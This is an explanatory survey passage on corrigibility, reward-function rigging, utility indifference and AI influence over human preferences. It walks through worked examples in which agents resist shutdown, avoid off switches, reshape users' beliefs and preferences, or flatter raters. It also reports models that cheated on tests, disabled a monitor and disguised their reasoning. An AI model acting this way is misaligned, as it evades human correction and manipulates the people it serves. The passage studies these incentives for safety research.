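Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a 4-by-3 grid. Money lies one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money earns 10 under the banker function, taking the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives the two functions equal weight.

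The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first as its goal. The "counterfactual" agent's goal is the one it would have learned by walking straight to the mother, whose answer the experimenters counted as correct. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 training runs for each set of beliefs.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
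|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either, but they agree | Asks the father and follows the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Even when the standard agent knows the mother will say banker, it walks to her and back, because its reward function changes only when it hears her answer. Going straight to the money would score higher on both reward functions. When the agent knows both parents would say doctor, it doesn't ask either of them, because that lets it keep giving the banker function half weight.

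These two failures do not depend on whose answer is correct, but the difference in the third row does. If the father were the authority, the standard agent would get 5.2 there and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The grid is tiny, and the agents' beliefs about the parents were guaranteed to be correct. The experiment confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these strategies, but it does not show how often they would arise in practice.

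### Treating the goal as a fact to discover

One remedy is to assume that the right goal already exists and have the agent infer it. Everitt and colleagues call this "direct learning". If the user's feedback doesn't directly affect the world or the reward, and carries information only about the goal, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy.

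The agent must know how feedback relates to the goal. It cannot learn this relation from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify it. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. This assumption does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with, which is why value reinforcement learning needed its extra constraint.

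Uncertainty about the goal does not help if the designer has misjudged what the agent should be uncertain about. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

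*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a similar failure. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 to a person, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which is right. There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person advises. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other cases contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the expected result is negative.

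An off switch does not help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because its faulty function assigns higher utility to carrying on. Building in obedience raises the expected result to 0.9, but the agent may then find a way to avoid any situation in which the person can use the switch. Carey argues that designers want an off switch precisely for cases where they have made some other mistake.

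Even a correctly specified agent might go too far in seeking information. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user. This is not rigging, since the agent is trying to learn the truth, but the user would probably not want this.

### The goal it would have learned

Another remedy is to have the agent maximise the reward function that people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The designer doesn't have to say how feedback relates to the goal. Armstrong and colleagues explain the remedy with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the function that somebody wrote an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If it must maximise whatever is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the function itself. Under the remedy, the agent gains nothing by forging the message.

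More generally, the designer chooses a safe policy, and the agent's goal in each possible world is the one it would have learned there by following that policy. The agent's actual behaviour affects only what it finds out about this goal. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

The safe policy may do the job badly. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves this way. It loses 1 if it asks a customer for identification, or if a human inspector, who checks one customer in a hundred, finds a mistake. Half the customers are under age, and the robot judges age correctly by appearance only two times in three. Giving wristbands to customers who look old enough earns about 0.5 per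 customer, while giving them to everyone earns 0.99.

Armstrong and O'Rourke make the reward for serving a drink depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. Handing out extra wristbands now no longer gives the robot more customers it is rewarded for serving, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. It can do this without checking everyone's identification, even though the policy that defines its goal does check everyone.

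The agent has to predict what would have happened, which it can do only if the causes that shape people's feedback work the same way in the actual and imagined worlds. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, suppose the safe policy never plays chess, and people notice a flaw in the reward function only after watching a game. The agent could then disregard their attempt to fix it. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar limit, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

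Both remedies also leave the learning process unprotected. An agent that can replace its learning rule, and that judges the future by the new rule, can install one that makes it always conclude that the easiest goal is right. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent judge futures by its current learning process, just as a current-utility agent judges them by its current utility function.

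### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

A designer who wants to keep the power to change the goal at any time could instead make the agent indifferent to such changes. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose controllers can blow it up. The AI would normally try to seize the detonator, but it would have no reason to if it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on.

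The 2015 paper applies the idea to changes of goal. When an agent moves from utility function u to a new function v, its utility becomes

v − E[ v | the change happens ] + E[ u | the change fails ]

The second term subtracts what the agent expects under the new function, and the third adds what it would have expected under the old one. Suppose the chess agent expects 6 under its present function and 8 under a proposed one. After the change, it expects 8 − 8 + 6 = 6. If it could arrange to receive the constant function instead, it would expect 10 − 10 + 6 = 6. It therefore has no reason to resist the change or to steer it towards an easier goal. The last two terms are fixed after the change, so from then on the agent maximises v.

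The agent also has no reason to prepare for its new goal. An agent about to switch from chess to checkers would destroy every checkers board for a slight advantage in its current chess game. Armstrong accepts this as a consequence of indifference, though possibly an undesirable one.

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, found worse problems in a version that compensates an agent when people press its off switch. For example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery would not spend even a second making sure the machines stop when somebody presses the switch, because the compensation makes up for any utility it would lose if they kept running.

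The same agent also has a reason to press its own switch after bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the expected utility of waiting is 5. It could build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation equals that amount, so the agent values building the arm at 10.

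In Armstrong's original design, the change depends on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and the agent compares only worlds with the same history up to that event. The agent then has no reason to build the arm, because the compensation after tails is 0. But Soares and colleagues object that this design still makes the agent act on what amount to false beliefs. The agent behaves as if the change will never happen, so it will accept a bet that ruins it if the change happens.

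Other criticisms concern the compensation itself:

- Carey considers an agent that receives compensation only once it has reached a situation where people can switch it off. It will avoid that situation for the smallest gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. If the designer makes it exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined.
- Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that their version of the term is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal. However, this would leave the agent with a slight preference for easier goals.
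- The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* reports an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein to the minus sign in front of the new utility function. An agent that can lower the estimate of what the new goal is worth, without lowering its actual worth, increases its compensation.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which the method does work for an off switch. The most demanding condition is that an agent indifferent to shutdown will leave people watchful and able to shut down both it and any other agents it has created. That condition assumes much of what a designer would want the method to achieve.

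### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route to an agent that is "corrigible", meaning that it has no incentive to prevent people from correcting it. The agent can refuse any update to its goal at no cost, but earns slightly more if it doesn't. For each action, the reward is

(expected value of the action if the agent refuses updates) + (a small bonus if it accepts them)

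Suppose an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. If the agent refuses all requests, going straight to its target is worth 10 and pressing the button on the way is worth 9. Accepting requests adds a bonus of 0.1, so going straight and accepting them earns 10.1, more than any alternative. Pressing the button wastes time, because the score already assumes that no request will stop the agent. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and cares only about the present choice, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

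Hudson proves that the method works for any agent that doesn't value having a particular goal for its own sake, and that it doesn't reduce performance before the first request. The proof about performance assumes that other people respond to the agent's actions, not its goal. The method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so. An extended version also covers agents that the first agent creates, but it requires a list of the actions that would create an uncorrectable agent.

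In a gridworld with one authorised shutdown channel and one unauthorised one, the transformed agent usually disabled only the unauthorised channel, as intended. Agents with ordinary rewards, extra rewards for updates, or built-in obedience almost never did this. In a second test, where agents picked fruit, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

The August 2026 version of the paper also reports a test on three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo). They had to write programs that could pass a set of tests only by cheating. The instructions warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat.

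| Instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with a way to disable the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Pursue the transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before but almost stopped interfering with the monitor, which caught nearly all of them. The transformation should have this effect, since it doesn't change the original goal. But the models read the goal in their instructions, so the experiment tests whether they follow a stated scoring rule, not whether training on such a reward would give them the same disposition.

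Hudson's agent accepts updates to its goal but does not seek them. Like the ignorant agent, it plans as if its present goal will last, so an update may make its earlier work worthless. An agent that treats its goal as an unknown fact can instead consider several possible goals and avoid actions that would be disastrous under any of them. However, it may disregard a correction that it considers uninformative.

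## When the changing preferences belong to a person

An agent that learns its goal from people may try to influence both what they teach it and what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If training rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It will then help her become someone who eats badly without guilt. Alice ends up satisfied, but she might have been horrified if she had known at the start that this would happen.

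The assistant changes Alice's preferences, which its goal refers to, without ever editing the goal itself. Making it judge futures by its current utility function therefore doesn't help. If that function counts how pleased Alice is at each future moment, the assistant will protect the function from any edit and still have a reason to make her easier to please.

### A model with changing preferences

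Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action a in a state s, reaches a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model then has two parts that an ordinary decision process lacks:

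- The AI's action can change θ as well as s, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).
- Each θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), so the same event can get different scores.

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, a person's reward function can change over time. If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the AI should follow it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide whether to use the person's current evaluation or a later one.

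Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if the system leaves him alone. In his natural state he scores each exposure at −100, and as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him in his natural state. If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has when that step begins, exposing him at every one of H steps is worth

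−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. So if the system plans three or more steps ahead, it does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

This is the hedonistic way of scoring, except that the old preferences still apply to the step on which the change happens, as with Heinisch's Agent 2. With an endless future and a discount factor γ, influencing Bob is worth −100 + 100 × γ/(1 − γ), which is positive if γ is above 0.5.

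Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and people click according to the preferences they have at the time. The system can therefore learn to predict and change a user's preferences, as it can other parts of its environment.

### When influence pays in the long run

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper generalises the example. It covers a finite world without chance events, where the person has one of two reward functions and can switch from the first to the second but never back. Over a long enough planning period, every optimal policy makes the switch if the long-run average reward per step that the AI can get afterwards, as scored by the new function, is higher than the best it can get without ever switching, as scored by the old one.

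An agent can gain by changing a user's preferences because the change loses a limited amount of utility, while the gain grows with every step that follows. Suppose a user gets 5 per step from honest service and would get 6 after a change that loses 50 in total. The extra 1 per step makes up for the loss after 50 further steps. The theorem about utility rewriting relied on a function that any outcome satisfies, but here the new preferences only need to be slightly easier to satisfy. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the agent still benefits from influencing him for the same reason.

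A designer might therefore shorten the planning period. This rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for slower kinds, as it does for Bob. But it can also create an incentive for influence. In another example, clickbait gives users more immediate reward but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the later loss of reward and avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning periods.

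### Final and initial preferences

The system could also score every step by the preferences Bob has at the end, or by those he had at the beginning. For a Bob who starts in his natural state, constant exposure to conspiracy theories then has these values:

| Preferences that score each step | Value over H steps | Value over 3 steps | Does the system influence Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those he has at that step | 100 × (H − 2) | 100 | Yes, if H is above 2 |
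| Those he has at the end | 100 × H | 300 | Yes, always |
| Those he had at the start | −100 × H | −300 | No |

Judging by final preferences gives the system the most freedom, because Bob's original objection no longer counts. Even a single step of influence is worth 100, since the converted Bob scores it in retrospect. This objective is attractive because people often understand their experiences better afterwards, but that is a poor reason to trust a judgement the system has shaped. Carroll and colleagues liken the objective to the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. The model may learn to win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

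Optimising for Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". It could also affect a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants and then optimises for it over many conversations. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again periodically may not help, because by then he may sincerely want to stay as he is.

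An AI assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and endlessly encourage him to remain one, although he then scores each step at −10.

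A current-utility agent protects its own goal because that goal guides its later actions. Derek's assistant serves his initial preferences even if he comes to want something else, so it has no such reason to preserve them in Derek. It changes his preferences as a side effect of satisfying the initial ones. The assistant would make the same choice if the −10 were any lower number, so there is no limit to how unhappy this objective can make him.

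### Five other objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five more:

| Objective | How it chooses a policy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI | Gives the AI no credit for helping people improve on how they would have changed anyway, and can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Scores each step by the preferences the person has then, but forbids any policy that alters how those preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
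| Myopic | Looks only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still permits influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Scores every step by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which one is correct, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every possible reward function of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing, then picks one that cannot be improved for one function without making it worse for another | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

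ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) is their own proposal. Unlike the constrained objective, it allows influence as long as all of the person's possible selves consider the result no worse than if the AI had done nothing. A tutor could change what a student enjoys if the student would welcome the lessons both before and after. This matters because some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are useful mainly because they change people. But natural Bob ranks doing nothing above any influence, so the rule prevents the system from acting on him at all.

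They conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper that builds on this model, argues that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which preferences should count.

The examples are deliberately simple and prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often will with real users. The model also assumes that the AI knows how people's preferences change and that "doing nothing" is always a well-defined option. Carroll and colleagues point out that uncertainty about preferences would only make the problem harder. A more serious limitation is that Bob can score what happens to him but not the change in his preferences itself. A person who minds manipulation more than its results cannot directly express this in the model.

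We may not be able to tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose the −100 is a child's reaction to a first piano lesson and the +100 is the same child's enjoyment of later ones. The calculation is identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retelling Bob's story. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

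### The case for later preferences

The chess agent's designer has no reason to care that "return 1" gives every game the maximum score. A person's later preferences have a stronger claim, because the person who holds them has to live with the result. If Derek becomes a poet, for example, he will have to live a life he hates.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, defends a view of this kind. Suppose that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and if you stay single you will prefer to be married. According to Bykvist, prudence depends on how you feel about a life while leading it, not on how you would have felt about a life you never led. On this view, you should consider how a married you would feel about marriage and how a single you would feel about single life. Your present opinion of marriage matters only as evidence of these feelings.

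Present preferences may also be a poor guide to a life someone has not tried. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. Parenthood would leave less time for friends, which counts against it by Pettigrew's present values. But some friends who became parents came to value time with their child more than time with their friends, without liking their friends any less. Someone who consulted only their present values might never find out that the other life would suit them better.

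But later approval can be too easy to obtain. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has decided to have a baby but carries a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would eliminate this risk, and she would much rather have a child without it. But if she does conceive now, she will probably bond so strongly with the child that she would not exchange that child for any other. Her later approval would come from the bond, so it would not be evidence that conceiving now was the better choice.

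A similar problem arises when somebody else shapes the choice. A nudge changes how options are presented in order to steer people towards one of them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses an objection from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge into a life-changing experience may pass this test only because it changed the person's values. Bob's later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories would pass the test for the same reason.

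### People who choose their own outlook

People also influence their own preferences, by taking up a faith, moving to another culture or learning to want less. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model a person who chooses the "worldview" by which to judge experiences. At each step, the person takes an action and selects a worldview for the next step, which may be a mixture of several. Suppose the present worldview is α, and the person considers a future step with worldview β and action x. The value of that step is

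(1 − λ) × U(β, x) + λ × U(α, x)

Here U(β, x) is how good the action will seem at the time, and U(α, x) is how good it seems now. The weight λ measures how firmly the person holds to the present worldview, and Bernheim and colleagues call its opposite "mindset flexibility". The person cannot bind later selves and foresees that each will choose actions according to its own worldview.

If λ is 1, the formula scores the future as the current-utility agent does. If λ is 0, it gives the future worldview full weight and becomes the hedonistic formula. The person then adopts whichever available worldview gives the highest utility to the action it leads to, regardless of that action's utility under the present worldview. If one available worldview gives every action the maximum utility, adopting it is optimal, as it is for the chess agent. But the person in this model chooses from a limited set of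 worldviews, which may not include one like that. If it doesn't, a person who gives the future full weight adopts the most rewarding values available and still acts on them.

The model's main results concern values of λ strictly between 0 and 1, and they show that a little weight on the future can go a long way. Suppose a woman could be ambitious or contented, and could work long or short hours:

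| Worldview | Utility of long hours | Utility of short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 1 | 0 |
| Contented | 9 | 10 |

She starts out entirely ambitious, with λ at 0.85. Staying that way is worth 1 per step. If she became fully contented, she would work short hours, and the change would be worth 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 0 = 1.5. An equal mixture of the two worldviews gives long and short hours the same utility, 5, so she could adopt it and keep working long hours. That is worth 0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.6, so she moves halfway.

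Once she has the mixed worldview, she judges by it. Keeping it is worth 5 per step, and becoming fully contented is worth 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 × 5 = 5.75, so she changes again and cuts her hours. When she was ambitious, she could foresee this and would have preferred to stop halfway, but she could not make her later self stop there.

Bernheim and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one of two worldviews assigns more utility than the other to both actions. For any λ between 0 and 1, the person ends up with that higher-utility worldview after a finite number of steps, though a larger λ can slow the change. In a version where people also choose their future flexibility, anyone who moves to a mixture of the worldviews that still strictly favours the old action makes their next self as inflexible as possible. This protects the old action for a while, but the person still ends up with the higher-utility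 worldview.

Worldviews can last under other conditions. A person who puts enough weight on the present keeps a worldview that values its own best action more highly than any other worldview does. The ambitious worldview fails this condition because the contented one values long hours at 9. A mixture can also last, as Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, shows with a person divided equally between two worldviews. A compromise action is worth 0 under both. Each worldview also has a favourite action, worth 1 by its own standard and −3 by the other's, so the divided person values each favourite at −1. Converting fully to one side and taking its favourite action is therefore worth

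(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

The person converts if λ is below 0.5 and keeps to the compromise forever if it is above 0.5. This disproves a conjecture by Bernheim and colleagues that people with little flexibility always end up with a single pure worldview.

All of these results depend on comparing utilities across worldviews. If we subtract 9 from both of the contented worldview's utilities, long hours are worth 0 and short hours 1. Short hours still rank above long hours in that worldview, but converting to it is now worth only 0.15 to the ambitious woman, so she stays as she is. Liu stresses that such a shift can change which worldview a person chooses. The chess agent's utility functions are all defined to run from 0 to 1, but there is no agreed scale for comparing an ambitious person's satisfaction with a contented one's.

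In the model, an outsider could also change someone's values without persuading them of anything. Suppose a person has two possible actions and two possible worldviews, and neither worldview would make them more satisfied with both actions than the other would. Bernheim and colleagues prove that if the person expects one action to be unavailable for long enough, the person will immediately adopt the worldview that favours the other action, and will keep it once both actions are available again. A temporary tax or subsidy large enough to determine the person's action has the same effect.

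This theory describes how people behave, so λ is a trait of the person and not a recommendation, and Bernheim and colleagues do not need to rule out full weight on the future as a mistake. Liu warns anyone who wants to draw advice from the model that a person's experienced utility may settle at a certain level as their worldview changes, but this does not show which of several policies that produce different preferences is better for them.

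### How much weight later selves should get

Pettigrew asks how people should choose when their preferences may change. In one of the book's cases, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and the conservation job would suit her well. Police work would frustrate her at first, but people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. Once her values had changed, police work would suit them very slightly better than conservation work would suit her present ones.

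Pettigrew proposes that a person treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves. Susanne Burri explains the rule in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). For each possible outcome, the person takes a weighted sum of the utilities that their different selves assign to it, with weights that add up to 1. They then choose the option whose expected total is highest according to their present beliefs.

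Suppose Aneri rates conservation 0.7 and police work 0.4 by her present values, but would rate police work 0.75 by the values she would learn from doing it. If the later values have weight w, police work scores 0.75w + 0.4 × (1 − w), which exceeds 0.7 only if w is above about 0.86. With full weight on the later values, Aneri gives up her present ones for a gain of 0.05. The hedonistic agent reasons the same way, although Aneri's work would still have to meet the standards of her new values.

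According to Burri, Pettigrew's theory of rationality does not forbid this, because it requires only that the weights add up to 1. Pettigrew instead argues that some weights are more reasonable than others, because people have more reason to care about selves that are psychologically close to their present self, through shared memories and similar values. Giving those selves more weight keeps people from abandoning their values as soon as other values would be easier to satisfy. This approach differs from the current-utility rule because later selves still get some weight.

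Burri doubts that closeness can determine the weights. Suppose Fernando can commit part of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do so now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness gives more weight to his present, generous values. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits, although one could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's rule can allow for this, but only if somebody has already judged which values are better.

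An AI that served Bob by a weighted sum would face the same difficulty. Suppose that after the first step it gives weight w to the preferences of a converted Bob and the rest to those of natural Bob, its user at the start. Each further exposure to conspiracy theories is then worth 100w − 100 × (1 − w) = 200w − 100. If w is 0.6, each exposure is worth 20, so more than five of them outweigh the loss from the first step. If w is 0.5 or less, influencing Bob never produces a net gain. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, a rule that favours his present preferences will keep him one.
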